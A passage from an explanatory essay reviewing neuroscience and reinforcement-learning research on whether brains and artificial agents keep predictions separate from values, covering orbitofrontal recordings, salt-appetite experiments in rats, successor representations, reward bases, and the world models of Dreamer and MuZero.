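On the standard account of economic choice, the brain reduces each option to a single number and picks the option with the highest number. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) defines this value as a combination of everything that affects how desirable a reward is, including its size, its probability, the delay before it arrives and the effort it takes. This is an expected value adjusted for delay and effort. Many neuroscientists think the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) calculates it, but Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found little sign that it does so before a choice.

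Two monkeys chose between sugary drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of getting them (30% to 70%). Each option appeared as a pair of bars, one for each attribute, so an eye tracker could show which attribute a monkey was looking at. A bar's colour showed whether taller meant better or worse.

The colours also let Perkins and Rich test how the monkeys chose. If a monkey first combines the sweetness and probability of each option, it should make more mistakes when an option's two bars follow opposite rules. If it instead compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, it should make more mistakes when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, follow opposite rules. On trials where one option was better in both respects, accuracy fell only when bars of the same type followed opposite rules.

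An additive rule also predicted the monkeys' choices better than a multiplicative one. Under a multiplicative rule, such as expected utility, a higher chance of getting the drink adds more value when the drink is sweeter, whereas under an additive rule it adds the same value whatever the drink, so probability is one more attractive feature of the option.

This comparison isn't decisive, because both models used ranks from 1 to 5 instead of the actual percentages. In the multiplicative model, the ranks make the step from the lowest probability to the next count about three times as much as the step between the two highest. With the actual percentages, it would count less than twice as much. A multiplicative model that used those percentages might have done better.

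The neural evidence doesn't depend on that comparison. At any moment, about 10% of the 322 OFC neurons carried an integrated value for the option the monkey went on to choose, meaning they responded in the same direction to its sweetness and its probability. Between 20% and 30% responded to a single attribute. Almost none carried an integrated value for the rejected option, though a region where choices are made by comparing overall values would need integrated values for both options.

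The neurons' responses also depended on where the monkey was looking. About 200 milliseconds after its gaze landed on a sweetness bar, activity tended to rise with that option's sweetness and fall with the other's. When the monkey looked at the other sweetness bar, the pattern reversed. The same happened with probability bars. This would be expected if the OFC compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, each time subtracting the other option's value from that of the option the monkey is attending to. The effect was modest, with no more than about 10% of neurons reaching significance for an attribute at any one time.

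If the OFC works this way, a monkey can choose without first working out either option's overall value. Perkins and Rich suggest that the integrated signal, which appears later and only for the chosen option, reflects what the monkey expects from its choice and doesn't help to make that choice.

But their results don't show that the OFC keeps beliefs apart from utilities. Most of the neurons whose activity depended on where the monkey looked responded to whichever attribute it was looking at, so the same cell could signal a good chance of reward at one moment and a sweet drink at the next. The OFC also carried information about probability in this study, even though monkeys with OFC lesions can still track changing probabilities.

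### Evidence for an integrated value

Other recordings suggest that OFC neurons combine probability and size, at least when a monkey sees one offer at a time. O'Neill and Schultz (2018), in *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons*, used cues made of one or two bars. One bar meant a fixed amount of juice, and two bars meant an equal chance of either of two amounts. Three of the gambles had the same average, 0.3 ml, but different spreads. Of 126 neurons that responded to the cues, 42 coded expected value, 21 coded probability and 13 coded risk.

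For 34 of the 42 expected-value neurons, the response to the three gambles did not differ significantly from the response to a guaranteed 0.3 ml. The gambles never delivered 0.3 ml, so these responses can't simply have reflected an amount that had followed the cue before. But the two outcomes of a gamble were always equally likely, so a neuron could have produced the same result by averaging the heights of the bars. The "probability" neurons might have responded to the number of bars, since the only probabilities were 0.5, always shown with two bars, and 1, always shown with one.

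O'Neill and Schultz's results also give some support for separation. Thirteen of the 21 probability neurons coded neither expected value nor risk. An integrated value signal and a separate probability signal can evidently exist in the same small region.

Imaizumi, Tymula and colleagues (2022), in *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*, tested a much finer range, with ten probabilities and ten amounts of liquid combined into 100 lotteries. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, modifies expected utility by letting people distort probabilities before using them as weights. The value of a chance $p$ of getting an amount $m$ is

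$$V(p, m) = w(p)\,u(m),$$

where $u$ gives the utility of the amount and $w$ gives the distorted probability. The researchers recorded 686 neurons in the OFC and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is important for learning about rewards. In 164 of them (24%), activity changed in the same direction with probability and with amount. The prospect theory formula described these neurons better than plain expected value did in the striatum and the central OFC, though no formula clearly won in the medial OFC. A simple network built from the fitted responses made choices much like the monkeys' own.

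This is good evidence that some neurons carry a signal suitable for choosing between gambles. It is weaker evidence that they multiply probability by reward size, because Imaizumi and colleagues compared four multiplicative formulas but no additive one, and they set aside the neurons that responded to only one attribute. The conflict with Perkins and Rich may be smaller than it looks. Imaizumi and colleagues' monkeys saw a single lottery during the recordings, with no alternative, and Perkins and Rich suggest that neurons may combine attributes before a choice only when information about the alternative isn't yet available.

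Researchers have also found signals they call value far outside the OFC. Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023), in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, recorded 5,332 neurons in mice that had learned that certain odours led to a reward always, half the time or never. Every region they sampled, including motor and olfactory areas, contained neurons whose responses scaled with these odds. They called these neurons value cells, but the reward was always the same, so the odours differed in value only because they differed in the probability of reward. A neuron that tracked only this probability would also have counted as a value cell. The experiment shows that information about expected reward is widespread, but it can't show whether that information is a belief, a value or a mixture.

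### Whether the brain has a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain routinely uses values at all. They question the idea of a common currency, a single internal scale on which an orange, an hour of free time and a drink of water each have a definite worth. Worth on such a scale is close to utility in the strict sense. If they are right, many choices may involve beliefs but no utilities of this kind, and the question of whether the two are represented separately would not arise for those choices.

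They point out that an agent can often choose without such a scale. Someone looking for a flat could compare the rents and, if one is much lower, take that flat without checking anything else. If the rents are similar, they could move on to the next attribute. Such rules reproduce many of the oddities in how people choose between gambles, including circular preferences. When people can decide which information to uncover, they tend to look at one attribute across all the options instead of one option at a time, and Perkins and Rich's monkeys behaved similarly.

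An agent can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system that learns a policy by strengthening actions that turn out better than expected might end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes one of the best actions, but nobody could tell from its weights that two drops are better than one, or that the fourth action is as good as the third.

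People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. If they had learned how much each option was worth, they would have chosen the one that sometimes brought rewards.

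Hayden and Niv argue that many neurons seem to code value because other things rise and fall with it, such as attention, arousal and how vigorously an animal is about to act. In some experiments, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse, which suggests that they signaled a preference between the two rather than a fixed value for each. When an experiment uses only a few rewards, some neurons that merely distinguish between them will by chance fire most for the best and least for the worst. Mixed selectivity also makes it harder to label a neuron by one variable that an experimenter picked.

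They propose two stricter tests of whether a neuron codes worth on a common scale. First, the neuron should respond to a new combination of two cues that each signal 0.1 ml of juice as it does to a single cue for 0.2 ml. Second, its response shouldn't change when something other than an item's worth, such as mere exposure to the item, alters an animal's preference. They knew of no experiment that had carried out the first test. On the second, they report that OFC activity does change when training shifts people's preferences without changing what the items should be worth to them.

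Defenders of the value theory can point to experiments that stimulate the OFC. Researchers have identified three groups of neurons there in monkeys choosing between juices: one group tracks the value of one of the offers, another tracks the value of the chosen offer, and the third tracks which juice the monkey chose. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022), electrical stimulation experiments have shown that the offer values are causally linked to choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak stimulation disrupts the comparison of the offers without altering their values. These results are hard to explain if the signals are by-products of attention or arousal with no role in choosing.

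There is also evidence that the neurons do more than distinguish one reward from another. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a review of theories of the OFC, notes that neurons there respond less to an odour that predicts a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odour still predicts the same juice, but the animal wants it less.

None of this establishes a common currency. Experimenters infer the values of the juices from the monkeys' choices, so a neuron that tracked the strength of a preference would fit the data equally well, and stimulating it would also affect choices. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) found that when monkeys saw two options in turn, many OFC neurons coded the difference in value between them. Hayden and Niv would count that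 difference as the result of a comparison, not as one of the values being compared.

They argue that it may be impossible even in principle to measure value independently of preference. That would weaken their own scepticism as well, because no experiment could then show that a neuron codes preference rather than value.

The lesion results hold whichever side of this dispute is right. A fixed set of action weights can't explain why a monkey that is full of peanuts avoids the objects that hide them, so the monkey must have some signal of how much it currently wants peanuts. But that signal could be specific to peanuts, and the monkey might never convert it to a scale that also applies to water or rest.

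### Outcomes that nobody cares about

Nearly all of these experiments used only rewards. A more likely reward is better news, so a neuron that seems to track probability may instead track how good the news is. Adding punishments helps separate the two, because a more likely punishment is worse news. But a more likely punishment is also more important to prepare for, so a signal that rises with the probability of both rewards and punishments might reflect how much is at stake rather than probability itself.

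A neutral outcome removes both problems. If its utility is zero, its expected value is $p \times 0 = 0$ whatever its probability, and nothing is at stake. Only a signal of probability itself should keep rising as the outcome becomes more likely:

| What the signal tracks | Likelier reward | Likelier punishment | Likelier neutral outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | Rises | Falls | No change |
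| How much is at stake | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Probability itself | Rises | Rises | Rises |

This is why the purest test of a value-free belief is the probability of something nobody cares about. *Neural Representation of Valenced and Generic Probability and Uncertainty* (Kim, Hellrung and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with 41 people in a brain scanner. Each person learned that certain patterns of coloured squares predicted a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral drink, either every time or half the time, and that another pattern predicted nothing. The pleasant drinks included fruit juice, the unpleasant ones were salty, bitter or sour, and the neutral one was a nearly tasteless solution of salts found in saliva. The researchers matched the drinks for each person so that the unpleasant ones were about as bad as the pleasant ones were good.

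Activity in the front part of the vmPFC and in the lingual gyrus, a visual area at the back of the brain, rose with the probability of all three kinds of liquid, with no significant difference between them. In a part of the medial prefrontal cortex near that vmPFC region, and in the right insula, a region folded into the side of the brain, activity rose with the probability of pleasant and unpleasant liquids but much less, if at all, with that of neutral ones. The brain therefore seems to have some signals for probability itself and others for the probability of things that matter.

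The scans covered only the lower part of the brain and used only three probabilities (0, 0.5 and 1). Every outcome was a drop of liquid in the mouth, so the areas that responded to all of them might have reflected the expectation of a drop rather than probability in general. Kim and colleagues found a separation between areas, but each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, so individual cells within those areas may still mix probability with value.

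Participants rated a pattern faster when it predicted a pleasant or unpleasant liquid with a higher probability. They had learned what the patterns meant before they entered the scanner, but the probability of the neutral liquid had no detectable effect on their speed, so their response times did not indicate what they believed about that liquid.

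## Cases in which wants change while knowledge stays the same

Recordings can show that the brain has separate signals for how likely an outcome is and how good it would be, but not that an animal can change one while the other stays the same. Satiation tests come closer to showing this, but a monkey has been full of peanuts before and may remember finding them less appealing then. Experiments with salt avoid this problem. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so an experimenter can give them a need for sodium that they have never had before.

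### A lever that predicts salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats to associate three metal levers with different outcomes. When the first lever slid into the cage with a sound, a tube delivered a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats received both liquids regardless of what they did. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

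After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic the effects of a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not tasted the salt solution since the injections, and had found it disgusting every time before. The rats treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not just made them more interested in levers in general.

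Later that day the researchers again delivered salt after presenting its lever, and the rats now reacted to the salt as they would to a pleasant taste. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats saw the lever without salt again. It had lost most of its attraction and partly repelled them again.

A model-free learner can't do this. It keeps one number for the lever and, after each experience, moves it by a fraction $\alpha$ of the prediction error:

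$$V(\text{lever}) \leftarrow V(\text{lever}) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{lever})\,\big]$$

During training, $r$ was negative every time salt followed the lever, so the stored value was negative too. Seeing the lever without salt could at most bring that value back towards zero. Nothing between training and test could have made it positive, so a rat that learned this way would have avoided the lever until it found out that salt now tasted good. The rats' later loss of interest is just as hard to explain, because they had liked the salt the last time it followed the lever, which should have left the stored value higher than it had ever been during training.

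The rats' memory must therefore have been more specific than "the lever signals something unpleasant." Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered the taste of salt itself and reassessed its appeal based on their current bodily state. In decision theory terms, the rats still believed that the lever led to salt, but the utility of salt changed from negative to positive.

This flexibility doesn't extend to everything a rat does. In some earlier experiments where rats had to perform an action to get salt, rats that were short of sodium for the first time did not pursue it until they had tasted salt again. Robinson and Berridge think that choosing an action relies on memories of how good its outcome was, and these rats had only bad memories of salt. In other experiments, though, sodium depletion did make rats press more on a lever they had learned to associate specifically with salt.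 Still, it seems that a new want can affect how an animal reacts to a cue before it affects what the animal plans to do.

### How the body's state changes a learned value

The experiment tested a model that Berridge and others had published four years earlier. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, kept the stored value of ordinary reinforcement learning but let the body's current state modify it at the moment when the animal meets the cue:

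$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \tilde r = \kappa\, r_t \ \ \text{or}\ \ \tilde r = r_t + \log \kappa$$

Here $\tilde V$ is how much the animal wants what the cue predicts, and $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the animal's state. If the state is the same as during learning, $\kappa$ is 1 and the learned value is unchanged. An appetite raises $\kappa$ above 1 and satiety lowers it below 1.

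The multiplicative version suits ordinary hunger, but it can't turn disgust into attraction. Suppose a lever that signals salt has a learned value of −1.3, and sodium depletion raises $\kappa$ to 5. Multiplying gives −6.5, so the rat should find the lever even more repellent. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, which is about 1.6, gives 0.3, so the rat should approach. Making $\kappa$ negative would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the ranking too, making the most disgusting of several salt solutions the most attractive. Yet when a change of state reverses an animal's attitude to a whole group of tastes, the one it liked best often remains the best.

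The formula describes the reversal better than it explains it, because it has no term for what the cue predicts. Zhang and colleagues give each appetite its own $\kappa$, which acts mainly on cues for the matching reward. This only works if the brain already has a record that one lever means salt and another means sugar. The model therefore assumes the belief and adds a rule for how utility changes. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) addresses where such changes come from by simulating an agent whose drive depends on how far its body is from a healthy balance.

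Recordings from single neurons fit the model. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, rats learned that one tone predicted the same kind of very salty solution and another predicted sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which relays much of the output of the brain's reward circuitry, fired strongly only for the sugar tone. Once the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly for the salt tone, even though the rats had not tasted salt in that state. Their response to the sugar tone did not increase.

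A second experiment separated wanting from both prediction and pleasure. Rats learned that one cue came first, then another, then sugar. The first cue was the most informative because it predicted everything that followed, while the second came just before the sugar and prompted the rats to look for it. Repeated doses of amphetamine, or a single dose just before the test, mainly strengthened the response to the second cue. If the drug had raised what the rats had learned to expect, the response to the first cue should have grown most, and if it had made sugar more pleasant, the response to the sugar should have grown. Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain how someone with an addiction can crave a drug without expecting to enjoy it. The result also makes the salt experiment harder to interpret. A rat's approach to a lever measures how strongly the lever attracts it, which can differ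 from how good the outcome would be, and in the salt experiment attraction and enjoyment changed together.

It is less certain where in the brain the change comes from. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recently active neurons. The combination of sodium depletion and the salt lever raised it most in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that receives dopamine, and also in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. The level in the orbitofrontal cortex more than tripled on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

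Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded midbrain dopamine neurons in six rats. Normally, activity fell below baseline when the rats received salt and rose when they received sugar. When the rats were short of sodium, salt produced even higher peaks than sugar. The same tone came before both liquids, so these were responses to the liquids themselves, and the recordings can't show whether a cue for salt would have had the same effect.

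Dopamine neurons evidently receive information about the change, but they may not produce it. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left the rats' appetite for salt intact. When Verharen and colleagues silenced the accumbens, the rats drank less salt solution, but sodium-deficient rats still licked it an average of 323 times in an hour and drank hardly any water. The researchers concluded that the new appreciation of salt must arise elsewhere. However, the rats could taste the salt during these tests, so dopamine might still be necessary for a sudden attraction to a lever.

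### Storing predictions apart from rewards

A model-based agent could also adapt to a new want at once, but planning afresh for every choice takes a lot of computation. The successor representation needs less computation and also keeps predictions separate from rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explored whether the brain might use it.

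The scheme follows from rearranging the definition of value, which can be written as a sum over time:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\ \Big|\ s_0 = s\Big]$$

This adds up rewards moment by moment. One can instead go through the states $s'$ that the agent might visit, count how often it expects to be in each, discount the later visits, and multiply by the reward there:

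$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s'), \qquad M(s,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s' \mid s_0 = s)$$

The table $M$ is the successor representation. It contains only predictions about where the agent will go, and $R$ contains only rewards. Unlike a full model, $M$ doesn't record the individual steps. For example, it might record that someone leaving the office tends to end up at home, but not the route they take.

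Suppose that A leads to C, where there is a reward of 10, and B leads to D, where there is a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, $M(A,C)$ and $M(B,D)$ are both 0.9, so A is worth 9 and B is worth 0.9. (This version discounts a reward that is one step away, whereas the textbook formula for $V(s)$ counts it in full. For states with no reward of their own, the difference only rescales the values.)

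| What changes | Correct values of A and B | Values the agent calculates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9 and 0.9 | 9 and 0.9 |
| C and D swap rewards | 0.9 and 9 | 0.9 and 9 |
| A now leads to D, and B to C | 0.9 and 9 | 9 and 0.9 |

When the rewards swap, the agent only has to change two entries in $R$, and both values are immediately correct. When the paths swap, $R$ is still right but $M$ is out of date, and the agent keeps choosing A until it relearns $M$. A model-free agent, which stores only the 9 and the 0.9, would fail in both cases, while a model-based agent would succeed in both as soon as it learned of the change.

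In an example this small, the agent would discover the new path the next time it set out from A. Experiments therefore add an intermediate state and let the learner re-experience only the later part of the route. Russek and colleagues trace the idea to maze experiments with rodents, in which the experimenter either moves the food or blocks a familiar passage. An agent with a successor representation can adjust to the food's new location, but it will keep valuing places as if the blocked passage were open. Russek and colleagues suggest that the agent could update $M$ by replaying past experiences while it rests.

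### How people handle the two kinds of change

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues. Participants saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and were asked which of the two starting pictures they preferred. The right answer had changed in both conditions, but participants had not seen the starting pictures again before choosing.

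People performed well above chance, but far from perfectly, whether the rewards or the sequence had changed, and they did slightly better when the rewards had changed. A purely model-based learner should have handled both changes equally well, while a learner relying only on a successor representation should have failed completely when the sequence changed. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine the two strategies. People also took longer to answer after the sequence changed, as expected if they then had to work through the steps.

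The difference between the two conditions can have other causes. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced it with a neural network that has no table of long-run predictions. The network stores individual experiences along with their context and looks up similar ones when it has to decide. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write that there is substantial evidence that people and animals use successor representations, but that it was still unknown how these representations are acquired.

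### How old wants get into predictions

$M$ depends on what the agent wanted while it was learning, although this isn't apparent from the formula, because $M$ predicts where the agent will go, and the agent's wants shape its choices about where to go. $M$ is only correct if the agent keeps behaving the same way.

Suppose that room A has two exits, one leading to a reward of 10 in C and the other to an empty room E. An agent that knows this might take the exit to C 99 times out of 100. Then $M(A,C)$ is 0.891 and $M(A,E)$ is only 0.009. If a reward of 100 now appears in E, and the agent learns of it, the calculated value of A is

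$$0.891 \times 10 + 0.009 \times 100 = 9.81$$

An agent that always went to E would get 90. But this agent used to prefer C, so it still predicts that it will hardly ever be in E. If it could also go to another room worth 20, it would go there and pass up the 100, even though $R$ is up to date.

This entanglement is hidden because an experimenter could read $M$ and $R$ separately and change $R$ without changing $M$, yet the agent's former utilities would still influence its choices through $M$. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the same dependence to animals, whose learning about a place before it contains any reward varies with how they moved around in it.

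Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested whether people's predictions are biased in this way. Their 520 participants, half of them high-risk drinkers, navigated environments with ten states. Some looked for cash in a virtual apartment, and others collected glasses of their favourite drink in a virtual bar. After learning the best path, they started from later points and discovered a change. In one condition, the connections between states had changed. In another, a large reward appeared in a previously empty place that was not on the way to any reward, so people who had learned the best path would rarely have gone there.

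The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment had little trouble with changes in reward. But after a change in the connections, they switched to the new best path no more often than people in a control condition switched by mistake. This pattern fits a successor representation. However, they also handled the reward in the neglected place about as well as rewards in places they had visited more often. An ordinary successor representation would have failed there, just as the agent in the example fails to go to A.

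Musial and colleagues think people probably build their predictions as if they chose at random at each junction. In the example, such an agent would value A at $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 100) = 49.5$ and would go there instead of to the room worth 20. A table built this way doesn't contain the agent's old preferences, so it would separate beliefs from utilities more cleanly than the usual version does.

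The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and a model-based learner that picks up new rewards faster than new connections would produce a similar pattern. The random-choice version fit the data somewhat better. Response times are inconclusive. Participants answered faster on average after a change in the connections (529 milliseconds) than after a change in reward (576 milliseconds), which is odd if they were laboriously working through a model, but Momennejad and colleagues had found the opposite.

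High-risk drinkers used this strategy as much as low-risk drinkers did. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely less on it and more on stored expected values. If that is right, a person's surroundings can affect how separate they keep their wants from their predictions.

### Keeping kinds of reward apart

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simpler way for an animal to adapt to its needs. The animal learns a separate value function for each kind of reward, such as food or water, using ordinary model-free learning. When it has to choose, it weights each one by its current need and adds them up:

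$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i\, V_i(s)$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the expected discounted amount of reward type $i$, and $m_i$ is how much the animal currently wants that type. Suppose a lever has $V_{\text{salt}} = 0.9$. If salt is normally repellent, with $m_{\text{salt}} = -1$, the lever is worth −0.9. When the rat runs short of sodium and $m_{\text{salt}}$ becomes +1, the lever is immediately worth 0.9, and nothing the rat has learned needs to change.

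Despite their name, the separate value functions are closer to beliefs than to utilities, because each estimates how much of something to expect and how soon. The utilities are in the weights. But each function also combines the chance of reaching a reward with its size, so if a water source dries up, the animal has to relearn its expectations about water by experience. An agent with a successor representation could instead change one entry in $R$. Each function also depends on how the animal behaved while learning, so the animal's old wants still have a hidden influence on it.

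Storing a separate value function for each kind of reward takes much less memory than a successor representation. For 100 places and three kinds of reward, the value functions have 300 entries in total, while a successor representation has 10,000. The low memory requirement matters because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. In a simulated grid with three objects, the agent's values matched those of a standard learner when all the rewards had equal weights, and they adapted immediately when the researchers halved one weight and set another to zero. The agent can't adapt to a reward that isn't a combination of the types it has been tracking.

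If the brain works this way, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to another. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in recordings from an earlier experiment in which a monkey saw pictures that predicted juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to the pictures for one of these rewards than the reward's value to the monkey would explain. The data came from 19 neurons in one monkey, and the researchers call the test preliminary.

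### Whether human values are part of the world model

Food, water and salt are innate rewards. People also value things like justice, which no sense organ detects. Beren Millidge, first author on *Reward Bases*, has proposed that human values are mostly concepts in a learned world model, and that people take these concepts from the language and culture around them. Millidge describes the proposal as speculative and expects much of the detail to be wrong.

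On this theory, the cortex learns a model of the world by predicting what a person will see and hear. People talk a lot about right and wrong, so concepts such as fairness become prominent in the model simply because they help to predict what people say and do. A different system, which learns from reward, then attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts. This system also generalises, so concepts that the world model represents as similar come to feel similarly good or bad.

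This would mean that learning facts can change values. If someone supports one policy and keeps hearing about it together with another, their world model will represent the two as more alike, and they may come to favour the second as well, even if the two have no logical connection. Unlike in the salt experiment, where a want changed while the world model stayed the same, a change in the world model would be enough to change a want without any new reward.

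Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work partly inspired the theory, puts more weight on innate drives than Millidge does. Millidge suggested that concepts take over when people's basic needs are met and strong rewards become rare. Byrnes replied that a well-fed person still wants to impress friends, and that this is the same kind of drive as hunger. Byrnes also sees no reason to give words a special role, since people easily value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge answered that "linguistic" was meant to cover abstract concepts in general, and that even the pursuit of status depends on learned ideas about what earns it. They agree that a learned value can become an end in itself, and Byrnes gives the example of wanting to act with integrity even when nobody would find out.

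Other critics dispute the assumption that the world model comes first and values are attached to it later. One argued that reward steers what the model learns from the start, so the model is never neutral between goals. Another noted that babies stare at faces long before recognising them is useful, and that adults may never consider an option because their model of it is so poor. Millidge accepted that goals affect what people attend to, but held that prediction drives most of the learning and that a purely predictive learner would discover faces anyway.

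The successor representation helps separate two claims in this dispute. The first is that wants can affect which parts of the world an agent learns about, as they do with babies and faces. The agent's knowledge then has gaps, but what it does learn about where each step leads can still be true whatever it wants later. The second is that wants can affect the content of the agent's predictions, as they do in $M$, and those predictions become misleading once the wants change. Millidge's reply works better against the first claim than the second, because a learner that predicts its own future perfectly will have its habits built into its predictions.

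Musial and colleagues' participants seem to have avoided the second problem. But the game had only four paths, and the researchers made everyone try each one once before choosing freely. People forming views about justice or a career don't get to try every alternative first, so their old preferences could influence their expectations far more.

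## Where game-playing networks and language-model agents keep their goals

People who build an artificial agent can decide in advance how much its predictions should depend on its goals. Dreamer and MuZero, two families of game-playing agents, both learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions, but their designers made nearly opposite decisions about what the model should predict.

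### Predicting everything, or only what matters for reward

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which has three parts. A world model predicts what would follow from each action, a critic estimates the expected value of the resulting states, and an actor picks the actions. The world model compresses what the agent sees into an internal state $s_t$, and training reduces this error:

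$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid s_t)$$

The first term is large if the model can't reconstruct the image $x_t$ from its internal state, the second if it mispredicts the reward $r_t$, and the third if it mispredicts whether the game continues, $c_t$. Other terms train the model to predict its own next state. The actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model generates.

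Because of the reward term, even this world model isn't fully neutral between goals. To test how much that matters, the researchers stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping the internal states on 14 tasks. Performance relied mostly on reconstruction, which doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a later version, Dreamer 4, that goes further. The researchers first trained its world model on recorded Minecraft video. They then added inputs that specify a task, along with small output networks that predict rewards and choose actions. The task inputs receive information from the rest of the network but send none back, so the task can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions. In the last stage, the researchers froze the main network and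 trained only the parts that choose actions and estimate values. This stage can't change the agent's beliefs about Minecraft, but the middle stage can, because it trains the shared network to predict video and rewards together.

Dreamer still wouldn't pass the salt test immediately. DreamerV3's actor chooses actions directly from the current state without planning ahead, so if someone replaced the reward predictor, the actor would keep pursuing the old reward until it was trained further. But that training could rely entirely on experience simulated by the existing world model.

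MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, does plan ahead. It searches through possible sequences of actions, with 800 simulations per move in board games. For each imagined step, its model predicts the immediate reward, the value and the policy, meaning the probability of each next move. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the training error is

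$$\text{error} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\,E_{\text{reward}}(k) + E_{\text{value}}(k) + E_{\text{policy}}(k)\,\big]$$

where $k$ counts imagined steps and each $E$ measures how far a prediction is from its target. The targets are the reward the agent actually received, an estimate of the return from that point on, and the move probabilities that the search recommended. No term compares a predicted board or screen with the real one.

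Suppose a door leads to a green room half the time and a blue room otherwise, and both rooms hold 4 coins. A model that represents both as one colourless room with 4 coins still predicts reward correctly. If green rooms later hold 10 coins and blue rooms none, going through the door is worth 5 coins on average, but this model can't work that out because it doesn't distinguish the two rooms. A model trained to reconstruct images would have kept the colours. MuZero might also keep them, but doing so wouldn't reduce its training error, because colour made no difference to its old goal.

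A model that is only right about value is called "value-equivalent", and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training in these terms. Such a model has to give correct results for a chosen set of policies and value functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that fewer models qualify as this set grows, until only the true one is left. An agent with one fixed goal can therefore use a very incomplete model of the world, but an agent that might be given any goal needs a complete one.

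In Go, MuZero's model supported planning as well as the real rules did, even in searches of 10 seconds, about 100 times as long as those used in training. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the model outside its intended use. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the resulting rewards. When the researchers removed the learned policy that normally guides the search, so that it explored all actions evenly, planning with the model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two.

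This resembles the problem with the successor representation, in which an agent's old habits shape its predictions. It isn't clear how much of the problem comes from MuZero's training objective, because any model that learns from an agent's own play, including DreamerV3, will have little data on actions the agent avoids. He and colleagues suspect that a model trained to reconstruct observations might generalise better when data are scarce, but they left that comparison for later work. They also tested new behaviour only with the old rewards.

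### Cheese in a maze

Many networks have no part labelled "world model" or "reward". They take in an image and output an action, and any goal has to be somewhere in between. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to locate a goal in a network with 3.5 million weights, which other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

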